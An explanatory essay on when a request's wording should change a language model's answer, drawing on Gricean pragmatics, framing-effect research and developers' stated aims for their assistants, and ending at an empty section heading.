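# When a Request's Wording Should Change a Language Model's Answer, and When It Should Not

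## What it means for a request's wording to matter

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use one through a chat window by typing requests in ordinary sentences. People can usually phrase a request in several ways, and the answer can change with the phrasing. Researchers call the size of that change prompt sensitivity, where the prompt is the text given to the model. Prompt sensitivity is often a defect, but people choose their words for reasons, and a model that ignored those choices would answer many requests incorrectly. It is hard to tell which changes of wording should change the answer.

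Three pairs of requests cover much of the ground. In each of them somebody hands over a paragraph for editing.

- "Polish this paragraph" against "Rework this paragraph".
- "Polish this" against "Please polish this".
- "Polish this paragraph", followed by the text, against the same request with an extra line break before the text.

Suppose a good human editor receives these requests. If the writer says "polish", she fixes the grammar, trims a clumsy phrase and keeps the argument in order. If the writer says "rework", she feels free to move the conclusion to the front or cut an unnecessary sentence, and the writer could fairly complain if she only added two commas. So "polish" and "rework" call for different edits. "Please" doesn't call for a different edit, though it might change the note she sends back with it, since people tend to answer courtesy with courtesy. She would probably not notice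 the line break.

### Literal content, intent and implicature

The literal content of a sentence is the meaning given by its words and grammar alone. For a statement, this is the set of conditions under which it is true. A request is neither true nor false, so its literal content is what someone would have to do to comply. Linguists call the study of the remaining meaning pragmatics, and *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes the linguist Gerald Gazdar's 1979 definition of it as meaning minus truth conditions. Philosophers still disagree about whether words and grammar fix a minimal content on their own or whether no sentence has a definite meaning until context contributes. This dispute makes little difference to the three pairs. "Polish" and "rework" are both vague, but they differ in what counts as compliance, while "please" and the line break don't change what counts as compliance.

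Whether the answer should change doesn't depend only on whether the request's literal content changes, because the writer's intent, or what she wants done, includes limits and preferences that she never states. An editor asked to "polish this paragraph" could switch the spelling from British to American without contradicting the wording of the request, but almost no British writer would want that.

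The standard account of how listeners infer intent from words comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, which means they contribute what the purpose of the talk requires at that point and expect others to do the same. Under his four groups of maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous (manner).

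Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it, which a listener can work out by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. A writer who asks an editor to check the commas implies that she is content with the rest, because under the maxim of quantity she would have mentioned other worries. This implication is weak, since she can cancel it by adding "and anything else you spot" without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she asked for a comma check and also asked that nobody look at the commas. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, describe cancellability as a standard test for separating inference from literal meaning.

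Of Grice's maxims, manner matters most here. His example is a reviewer who, instead of writing that a singer sang "Home Sweet Home", writes that she produced a series of sounds closely matching its score. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers wonder why the reviewer chose the longer one and conclude that the singing was awful. Similarly, "get this under a hundred words somehow" has the same literal meaning as "get this under a hundred words", but an editor would take "somehow" as permission to cut hard.

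Grice noticed that most implicatures survive a paraphrase because they depend on what the speaker said, not how she said it. Implicatures of manner depend on the wording, so they usually disappear when it changes. They are therefore the clearest case in which two requests with the same literal content should get different answers. But they arise only when the speaker departs from the normal way of talking. In most settings "please" is too ordinary to suggest one, and a stray line break is hardly a choice of wording.

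The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star", for example, both refer to Venus but present it differently. In an unpublished manuscript of 1897, he observed that two words can have the same reference and sense but differ in tone. "The dog howled all night" and "the cur howled all night" express the same thought, but "cur" also conveys contempt.

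Tone is evidence of the speaker's attitude, which sometimes bears on the answer. Someone who asks how to keep next door's "cur" out of the vegetables needs the same fence as someone who writes "dog", but a reply that gushed about the animal would be wrong for him. Similarly, "please" in a request to edit a paragraph is slight evidence of how the writer wishes to deal with the editor, and almost none about the paragraph. Even statements that must be true together, like "half full" and "half empty" said of the same glass, can carry different information.

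### What a language model does with a prompt

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other small units of text. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because developers have further trained the model on conversations, the text it produces takes the form of an assistant's reply.

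Adding "please" or a line break to a prompt changes the sequence of tokens a language model processes, and nothing in the model's basic design filters out differences that a human editor would ignore. Bila and colleagues contrast language models with an older kind of model that first computes a literal interpretation, then passes it to a separate component that draws inferences from context. A language model can only acquire such a division through training. Chance alone can also produce different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two answers may not come from the wording.

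Models change their answers when a request is reworded, and prompt sensitivity measures how much. It does not measure whether the change is warranted, so a large difference between the edits for "polish" and "rework" counts the same as an equally large difference caused by a blank line.

We can use Grice's pragmatics to judge a model's answers without supposing that the model reasons about a request as an editor would. The person who typed the request is human and had reasons for her wording, so we can ask what that wording supports. Gvoždiak argues that Gricean pragmatics rests on assumptions about human minds that suit predictive systems badly. This seems a fair objection to using it to explain what happens inside a model, but it has less force against using it to judge answers.

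### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider "the underlying intent and context" of instructions as well as their literal wording. It also limits what the assistant may do on its own initiative. The assistant may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but it must not write to the colleague unasked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries deal largely with teenage users and, in the August update, with false premises and the assistant's account of its own limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the passage on intent and literal wording.

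When someone asks the assistant to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text, OpenAI wants it to change only what the person asked it to change. In one example, a developer asks for type annotations in code that also seems to contain a bug. The assistant should add the annotations and leave the bug as it is. It should point out the bug if a person is reading the reply, but not if the reply goes straight into another program.

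Another of OpenAI's examples shows how a few words can change which response is right. A developer asks for a web form and adds "with no markdown formatting", markdown being the light markup that chat windows turn into headings and code boxes. The phrase suggests that a program will use the output, so the model should return only the code, without even a greeting, though the phrase mentions only formatting. Without the phrase, the better of the two sample replies is the one with a friendly opening and a formatted code block.

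According to OpenAI, the facts in a reply to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that tone and style may follow implicit cues, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instructions and should not "quietly drift based on vibes". So "please" may make the reply warmer, but it should not change the answer when a writer asks whether her paragraph contains a factual error.

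In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

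These are aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always meet them. Neither company wants an assistant that goes by literal content alone or one that treats a request as a loose hint about the user's deeper wishes.

### Over-reading and under-reading

The two errors in the constitution's examples are instances of over-reading, which means inferring more about intent than the wording supports, and under-reading, which means inferring less. An assistant over-reads if it responds to "polish this paragraph" by adding a new argument, or if it takes "please" as a sign of a nervous writer and softens every correction. It under-reads if it responds to "rework this paragraph" by adding only two commas. It also under-reads in the case OpenAI warns about, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, because nearly everyone who says this assumes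 the assistant won't delete everything.

The inferences that a request's wording supports depend on the speaker as well as the words. Bila and colleagues tested this with a block-building game. An instruction might call for three blue blocks and then a stack of "two blocks" beside them, and the natural inference is that those two are also blue. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when context supplied it. The other, Literal Lisa, also left out details when the natural inference was wrong, as it was in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. After each round the builder saw the structure the speaker had intended, and so could learn whose omissions to fill in from context. With Pia, the three models in the study (GPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) drew the natural inference in roughly 89 to 98 percent of cases.

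A second version of the game let the models ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the natural inference is right with probability *p*, building on it earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better whenever *p* is below three quarters. With Pia, *p* is 1, so a builder should act on the inference. With Lisa, *p* is one third, so drawing the same inference from the same words loses more than 3 points on average, and the builder should ask. In the first version, the models' confidence ratings reflected Lisa's lower reliability, but the models made poor use of that difference in the second. Bila and colleagues found that in some cases models asked too many questions regardless of the speaker, and in others they guessed when asking would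 have been better.

The two errors are opposites, so no overall level of sensitivity avoids both. If a model gave the same answer to every rewording, it would return the same edit for "polish" and "rework", and at least one of the two writers would get the wrong edit. A compromise between the two edits might disappoint both. Requiring the same answer only for rewordings with the same literal content would let the model distinguish "polish" from "rework", but it would still miss what "somehow" conveys. If every difference in the prompt could change the edit, a writer might get a worse paragraph because she hit the return key by accident, and she would have no way of knowing why.

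Aiming for a moderate amount of sensitivity to wording doesn't help either. Across the three pairs, the good editor changes the edit once, between "polish" and "rework". A model that returns the same edit for those two, ignores "please", and returns a different edit after a stray line break also changes the edit once, but it is wrong on two of the three pairs.

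## Logical equivalence and information equivalence

Asking whether two wordings mean the same thing might be a better test than counting changes. Under this test, only a difference in meaning could justify a different answer. Decision theorists apply a rule of this kind, called description invariance, to choices between options. It says that redescribing the same options in equivalent words should not change which one a person chooses. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1986 called this condition "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in theories of choice.

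Researchers call each description a frame, and a framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two equivalent frames. Framing effects are common, so either people are often irrational or "equivalent" needs a more careful definition than it usually gets.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people. The government can adopt one of two programs. 152 students read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another 155 read about them in terms of deaths.

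| Version | Certain program | Chose it | Risky program | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 of them means losing 400, so the certain program is the same in both versions. The risky program is also the same, and on average it saves a third of 600, or 200. Yet most students who read about lives saved chose the certain program, and most who read about deaths chose the risky one. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Later studies have not always found that the majority switches sides, but *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension* (Fisher, 2020) reports that they find a very robust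 shift in the same direction.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. The word "saved" tends to make people count gains from a reference point of 600 deaths, while "die" tends to make them count losses from a reference point of no deaths.

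Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape to show that the reversal is irrational. If a mountain looks taller than its neighbor from the east but shorter from the west, at least one view is misleading, because the mountains haven't changed. They argued that, in the same way, a preference between two options should not reverse when only the description changes.

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that being cautious about gains and bold about losses can cost people money. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In one, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Nearly three quarters made both choices, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent made the opposite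 pair of choices, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better however the gamble turns out. When another 86 people were offered the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one.

This harm is real, and even critics of the view that framing effects are irrational accept it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, grant that two choices can be harmless separately and harmful together, though they doubt that such carefully built pairs are common outside the laboratory. But the example involves actual gains and losses of money, not two descriptions of one outcome. It gives people a reason to check their choices against each other, but it doesn't show when two descriptions are equivalent.

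### Whether the two versions mean the same

The usual standard is logical equivalence, which holds between two statements when each must be true if the other is. "85 percent of patients survive at least five years" and "15 percent of patients die within five years" clearly meet it. The disease problem is less clear, because "200 people will be saved" implies that 400 will die only if we add that 600 are at risk and that no one else will be saved. Several critics have objected to the second assumption.

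Anton Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the lives-saved version describes the certain program incompletely, because it never mentions what happens to the other 400 people. The risky program has no such gap. When he told participants both how many people would be saved and how many would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. This fits his view that people were filling the gap in different ways, but it doesn't prove it, because the full description also changes the tone. Fisher notes that negating a positive word such as "saved" gives it a mixed tone, which may also weaken a framing effect.

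David Mandel proposed in 2014 that people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". People often use numbers this way. Someone who asks whether you have ten dollars wants to know whether you have ten or more. On this reading, the majority in both groups chose sensibly. If the certain program saves at least 200 people, it does at least as well on average as a gamble that saves an average of exactly 200. If the certain program lets at least 400 people die, a gamble with an average of exactly 400 deaths does at least as well.

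McKenzie and colleagues reply that the same framing effect appears in gambles for money, where "at least" is an implausible reading. Someone offered $500 for certain in an experiment has little reason to expect more. Mandel's proposal might still be right about the disease problem, but it can't explain all framing effects of this kind.

Bart Geurts argued more generally in 2011 that if two phrases mean the same, swapping one for the other should not change the meaning of a longer sentence. But "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is natural to say, while "It's good that 400 people will die" is appalling. Geurts concluded that the phrases differ in meaning, and that description invariance, which requires the same response whenever two descriptions state the same facts, is therefore the wrong standard.

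The test does detect a difference, but it also detects many that should not change the response. Frege's two names for Venus fail it too, because a person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is. If failing the test were enough to justify a different response, almost any rewording could justify one. McKenzie and colleagues similarly find it unclear why a difference in meaning should matter to a choice unless it also gives the person choosing relevant information.

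These disputes are about how people understood the options. *On glasses half full or half empty* argues that, throughout the debate, we can ask whether a choice was rational only after settling on a rational interpretation of the options. The same applies to an assistant's replies, because we can't say that the assistant wrongly gave two answers to one request until we know whether it had good reason to treat the two wordings as different requests.

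### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie object to the standard view, arguing that even perfect logical equivalence between two frames would not make it irrational to respond to them differently.

Any fact has endless logically equivalent descriptions. A cup that is a quarter full is also three quarters empty, 25 percent full, and twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. A speaker who reports the fact must pick one description, and her choice varies with what she knows and how she feels about it, whether or not she notices. A listener can therefore learn about her knowledge and attitudes from the description she picked. If what he learns bears on his decision, it would be odd to call him irrational for using it.

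Sher and McKenzie put this in terms of probability. Suppose a speaker must say either "A" or "B", two logically equivalent sentences, and let C be some background fact that the listener is unsure of. If she is more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then hearing "A" should make the listener more confident of C than hearing "B" would. In symbols, writing P(C | "A") for the probability of C given that she said "A":

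If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. The die had either one black side and five white ones, or five black sides and one white one. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice, so the rarer color often came up more times than expected. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of participants described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rare color on their die, compared with 36 percent if black was the common color.

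Suppose a listener can't see the die and thinks the two kinds equally likely. If he hears "black three times out of six", the probability that black is the rare color rises from one half to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent. If he hears "white three times out of six", it falls to 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 percent. The two reports are logically equivalent, since every roll was black or white, but he should bet differently after each.

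Sher and McKenzie point out that a listener never receives a bare fact. He learns that the speaker said "A", which is not logically equivalent to the speaker's having said "B". He can therefore draw different conclusions from the two sentences even when A and B are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie accept that A and B themselves support exactly the same conclusions, since each implies the other. If experimenters could "surgically implant" statements in people's heads, the choice between A and B should make no difference. But experimenters have to use sentences, and participants hear those sentences as somebody's choice.

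Sher and McKenzie call what reaches the listener in this way information leakage. Their *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) proposes a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to his choice from which one the speaker used. Sher and McKenzie keep description invariance in a revised form, in which information equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision, but they reject the version that requires only logical equivalence.

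Information equivalence is harder to check than logical equivalence. We can usually tell whether two sentences are logically equivalent by reading them, but to tell whether they are information equivalent, we have to know how people actually talk, which takes observation or experiment. The answer also depends on the decision being made. "Polish this" and "please polish this" are information equivalent, or very nearly, for deciding how to edit the paragraph, but they may not be for deciding how warmly to word the note that goes back with it. It also depends on what the listener already knows, because a listener learns nothing from a hint about something they are already sure of.

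### Cups, research teams and basketball players

The argument matters in practice only if speakers choose frames in regular ways and listeners pick up on the pattern. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested both in 2003 with cups of water. People were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had been full before than if it had been empty. Other participants read that someone had described a glass as "half empty" or "half full" after the amount of water changed, and guessed how full it had been before. More of them guessed that it had been full when the description was "half empty" than when it was "half full".

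People normally describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the less usual choice and a stronger hint about the glass's earlier state. Listeners inferred from "half empty" that the glass had been full more readily than they inferred from "half full" that it had been empty. This effect resembles Grice's implicatures of manner.

The participants had answered these questions on paper and might have guessed what the researchers wanted. In 2006, Sher and McKenzie therefore replaced the questions with a simple physical task. An experimenter gave each participant two clear cups, one full of water and one empty, and asked them, as if to get things started, to pour water from one cup to the other and then place "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked spot. After pouring, both cups held the same amount. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one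 that had been full. The pattern also held for quarters and three quarters, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants did not know the purpose of the task.

In all of these cases the speaker compares the thing with a reference point, such as its earlier state or the usual value, and mentions whichever part is larger than at that reference point. Medical descriptions work the same way. McKenzie and Nelson described a new treatment as having either a 50 percent survival rate or a 50 percent mortality rate. People given the survival rate were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients. A patient who doesn't know the usual figures therefore has reason to think better of a treatment described by its survival rate.

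This would explain a standard finding about attribute frames, which describe one feature of a thing in either positive or negative terms. People rate ground beef more highly if the label reads "75% lean" than if it reads "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. On Sher and McKenzie's account, shoppers also infer that the beef is leaner than most, since otherwise whoever wrote the label would more likely have mentioned the fat.

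Speakers have other reasons for their choices besides a reference point. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, examined the tendencies to name the part that has grown and to name the larger part. The first tells the listener something about the past, but the second tells him nothing new, because the percentage already gives the part's size. If a butcher writes "85% lean" only because 85 is more than 15, shoppers learn nothing from it about other beef.

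Attitudes can also guide a speaker's choice of wording. In a 1989 study by Dennis Duchon and colleagues, people playing supervisors gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant team, admired by its field and working on very hard problems, or a hopeless one with the same record of successes and failures. Participants then described the team to a manager, and those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its successes. So a supervisor who hears about successes has some evidence, beyond the number itself, that the speaker thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation.

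None of this shows that inferences cause framing effects, because people might draw the inference and separately respond favorably to a pleasant word. In 2017, Lim Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Johannes Müller-Trede tried to isolate the inference in two experiments, which Leong (2020) reprints in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*. Some participants read that a basketball player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then rated his value to a team. Those who read "made" valued him more. Other participants read the same descriptions but guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" guessed lower.

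Leong and colleagues then showed one of these guesses to each person in a new group that had seen neither frame. These people read that the player made 40 percent of his shots and missed 60 percent, along with the guess, which was presented as background information about typical players. They valued him more if the guess came from somebody who had read "made". The inference alone produced a difference much like the original framing effect.

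That makes the inference sufficient for an effect, though pleasant associations may still add to it in ordinary cases. The other experiment tested whether the effect shrinks when people don't need to infer. The choice between "made" and "missed" mattered much less to participants who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew how well players usually shoot. The choice between survival and death rates in a medical description affected them as much as anyone else, so they were not simply harder to sway.

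Rewording a hypothesis can have a similar effect. In 2000, McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen asked people to imagine that everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis that people with personality Y have genotype B. Others tested the hypothesis that people with genotype A have personality X, which is logically equivalent because both hypotheses rule out only the combination of A and Y. Everyone then learned of one person with A and X and another with B and Y. Both people fit either hypothesis, but participants mostly judged the stronger evidence to be the person with the genotype and personality named in the hypothesis they were testing.

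This can be reasonable, even though it looks like a mistake in logic. People tend to state hypotheses about rare things, and a match between rare things is stronger evidence than a match between common ones. If somebody suspects that dwarfism leads to extra fingers, a person with dwarfism and eleven fingers is much better evidence than a person of ordinary height with ten. When McKenzie and Mikkelsen used familiar conditions and reminded people which were rare, the effect of the wording almost disappeared. As with the basketball experts, people relied on the wording when they lacked the information in another form.

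### "Girls are as good as boys at math"

A sentence can convey something that its speaker would deny. "Girls are as good as boys at math" and "boys are as good as girls at math" both express equality, but each implies that the group named last is the standard for the other to meet. Similarly, we say that a local café is as good as the ones in Paris, but the reverse would sound strange.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences of this kind in two experiments with 1,593 participants, and preregistered their analysis plans. Participants read a short report of a study in which girls and boys did equally well on math tests. For half of them, every comparison in the report put girls first and boys last, and for the other half the order was reversed. All participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled at math, and copy out the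 part of the report that had most influenced them.

The second experiment had two parts. The first used children from Alberta and Manitoba, and the second used children from Montana and Wyoming. Holmes and colleagues chose the two states because people in a pretest had no clear view about which state's children were better at math.

| Group judged better at math | When named last | When named first |
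|---|---|---|
| Boys, among readers who did not cite the comparisons | 77% | 35% |
| Boys, among readers who cited them | 51% | 29% |
| Children from Alberta | 58% | 45% |
| Children from Montana | 65% | 43% |

The order changed the judgment in every case, including the one that involved no stereotype. A strict reading of "as good as" doesn't explain this. The phrase can mean "at least as good as", which would leave open that girls are better and rule out that boys are, but participants shifted toward judging boys better.

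Holmes and colleagues also measured how well each participant could draw the inference. Participants read about two journalists who wanted to report accurately that two invented peoples had performed equally well on various tests, but who privately believed stereotypes that one group was better. They guessed which sentence one journalist would write given his beliefs, and what the other believed given her sentence. In the experiment with girls and boys, people who favored the group named last answered 80 percent of these questions correctly on average, compared with 70 percent for people who favored the group named first. The gap was similar in the second experiment. People who were better at working out what a speaker assumes were therefore more likely to show the framing effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effect is simply a lapse in reasoning.

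But readers can draw an inference without accepting it. Those who cited the comparisons as their main influence answered the journalist questions about as well as other readers, yet they were less likely to favor boys when the report named boys last. Holmes and colleagues think these readers noticed the implication and rejected it because it matched a stereotype. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since it rests on reasons people gave afterwards. Their explanation does fit the results for Montana and Wyoming, where readers had no stereotype to resist and those who cited the comparisons responded much like those who didn't.

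Rejecting the implication seems the better response here. The report described test scores from some seven million students, which can hardly be outweighed as evidence of children's math ability by the order of two nouns in a sentence. The order is decent evidence only of what the writer takes for granted.

### Why the speaker's reason must also justify the response

The math sentences show that a wording can reveal something without justifying a different response. McKenzie and colleagues set a formal requirement for any defense of a framing effect that appeals to information leakage. The background conditions that lead speakers to choose a frame must also justify how listeners respond to it.

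Attribute frames meet both parts of the requirement. Speakers tend to mention a treatment's survival rate when it is higher than usual, and a higher rate is a good reason to think well of the treatment. They tend to mention a research team's successes when they admire the team, and a knowledgeable person's admiration is a reason to fund the team.

The requirement also separates the requests to the editor. People usually write "please" to be polite, which is no reason to edit the text differently. They write "rework" instead of "polish" because they want bigger changes, and this justifies a different edit. A stray line break doesn't meet the requirement because typically nobody chose it. Requests are in one way easier than descriptions. A doctor's choice of words is evidence about the doctor, and the patient still has to work out what it implies about the treatment. An editor mainly wants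 to know what the writer wants, so evidence about the writer is already evidence about the right response.

Nobody has shown that the disease problem meets the requirement. Each version of the problem describes both programs in the same frame, either lives saved or deaths. A defender would have to explain why a speaker's choice to describe both programs by lives saved gives listeners a reason to prefer the certain one.

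Sher and McKenzie reported some early evidence on this. They showed people both programs, with the lives saved and the deaths spelled out, and asked which they preferred. The participants then described the programs to an imaginary committee, choosing "be saved" or "die" for each outcome. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81 percent described it by the number saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the certain program carries information about the speaker's preference, and a committee that trusted the speaker could reasonably take that preference into account.

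However, people described the gamble in the same mixed way whichever program they preferred, as a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 will die, and few listeners would infer much from that. The original problem also words the gamble differently, and what a listener can learn from a frame applied to both programs need not be the sum of what he could learn from each separately. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie told some participants to persuade a listener to pick the certain program, and these participants favored "saved" for both. This shows that people can predict the effect of the wording when told to exploit it, but not that they choose words this way in ordinary talk. Sher and McKenzie wrote "we do not know" about whether important information leaks in such problems, and in 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still considered the matter unsettled.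 They defend people's answers to the disease problem by arguing instead that people may have no settled preference between the programs for the wording to overturn.

### What people say about their own answers

Kahneman came to think that decision makers, rather than theorists, should judge whether two problems are equivalent. In 2000 he wrote that he and Tversky had left this to the decision maker, who should consider both versions and say whether their differences justify different choices. They were confident that people would say the differences do not. In 1984 they had reported that people shown their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wished to be consistent, even while both answers still appealed to them. But Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures, and McKenzie and colleagues describe the reports as anecdotes.

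In a study published in 1993, Deborah Frisch gave people both versions of the disease problem and asked those who had answered inconsistently whether the two should be treated the same. In one experiment 69 percent said yes, and in another 47 percent did, so between about a third and a half of them saw nothing wrong with answering the two versions differently.

In one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants considered a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80 percent of patients or that 20 percent remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements are equivalent. Just over half of the participants said the patient should let the doctor's choice of words influence her. Some participants had first read an argument that the wording is irrelevant, some an argument that it may convey the doctor's attitude, some both, and some neither. The arguments made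 no significant difference.

In another experiment on ground beef, participants rated how lean or fatty they thought beef was when described as "85% lean" and again when described as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When the experimenters put the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, 15 percent of participants revised a rating, mostly to make the two match. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to give different ratings, on an 11-point scale with 6 in the middle. Those who had done so averaged 6.4, and everyone else averaged 3.3. Reading arguments on both sides made people slightly more tolerant of responding to the wording, raising these averages to 6.6 and 4.4.

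The disease problem gave a similar but weaker result. In a slightly altered version, 71 percent chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 55 percent when they read about deaths. About a fifth of participants answered the two wordings differently. They rated giving different answers as somewhat reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), while the rest were close to neutral (0.1). These figures cover only the 53 percent who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question about the arguments, so they may not hold for people in general.

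The people who find this reasonable are those who have just given two different answers, and they may be defending themselves. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the wording of the arguments could also have affected the results, and they cite a 2022 study by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck that took another approach and reached rather different results. The surveys are still evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's claim about what people wish for. Judged by the decision makers themselves, the doctor's two sentences are equivalent for some people and not for others.

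Patients' opinions about framing can't settle whether a patient should read anything into "20 percent remain sick." That depends on when doctors put it that way. If doctors choose those words more often for treatments they think poorly of, the half who would ignore the wording are missing useful evidence. If a hospital's standard leaflet uses the sentence for every treatment, the other half are inferring an opinion that the wording doesn't convey.

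## Whether the speaker chose the words for a reason

Much ordinary wording may be like the sentence in the hospital's leaflet, which nobody chose with a particular treatment in mind. A writer who asks a model to "tidy up" a paragraph instead of "clean it up" might want a lighter edit, or might have typed the first phrase that came to her. Linguists have argued for decades about how often such differences carry meaning, and psychologists have studied what listeners do when they suspect that a difference is meaningless.

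### One meaning for each form

The American linguist Dwight Bolinger held that a difference in grammatical form always brings a difference in meaning. In *Meaning and Form* (1977), he argued that languages naturally keep one form for one meaning, and that pairs of forms that look interchangeable differ in some context. For example, "she sent the letter to Chicago" sounds normal, but "she sent Chicago the letter" sounds odd unless "Chicago" means people who will receive it, such as a branch office.

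Adele Goldberg gave this idea its best-known form in *Constructions* (1995). Under her principle of no synonymy, two constructions that differ in syntax must also differ in semantics or pragmatics. Goldberg counts style and formality as part of pragmatics, which makes the principle much easier to satisfy. For example, "the report on which I am working" and "the report I'm working on" satisfy it if the first is merely more formal, but an editor would do the same work whichever phrase a request used. So even if the principle holds for every pair of wordings in English, we can't use it to tell which pairs call for different responses.

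Tachihara and Goldberg (2019), in *Reduced Competition Effects and Noisier Representations in a Second Language*, found that native speakers strongly dislike a novel phrasing when a conventional one expresses the same message. People using a second language accepted such phrasings more readily. "Explain me this" is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate choice when it comes from a learner of English, who probably just wants an explanation, than when it comes from a native speaker, who may be joking.

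The sociolinguist William Labov began with cases where the meaning clearly stays the same. In 1962 he visited three New York department stores and asked the staff for directions to something he knew was on the fourth floor, listening for the "r" in "fourth floor", which many New Yorkers dropped. At Saks, the most expensive store, 62 percent of the staff pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51 percent at Macy's and about 20 percent at S. Klein, the cheapest. The directions were the same with or without the "r", and Labov treated such variants as ways of saying the same thing, which share their truth conditions and differ only in social or stylistic significance.

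Sociolinguists soon applied the idea to grammar, for instance by counting "they broke the window" and "the window got broken" as variants. Beatriz Lavandera objected in *Where Does the Sociolinguistic Variable Stop?* (1978). Dropping an "r" doesn't change the message, because a single sound has no meaning of its own. But words and constructions have meanings, so a researcher can't assume that two of them mean the same thing. If one social group uses "got broken" more often, its members might be putting the same message differently, or they might more often have reason to leave out who broke the window. Lavandera suggested that researchers outside pronunciation should require only that variants serve comparable functions.

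Her objection seems right, and it applies to requests too. A stray line break, like a dropped "r", has no meaning of its own. "Tidy" and "clean" do have meanings, so anyone who calls them interchangeable has to show that they are. But even if two words can differ in meaning, a particular writer may not have chosen between them because of that difference.

### Variation that follows ease of speaking

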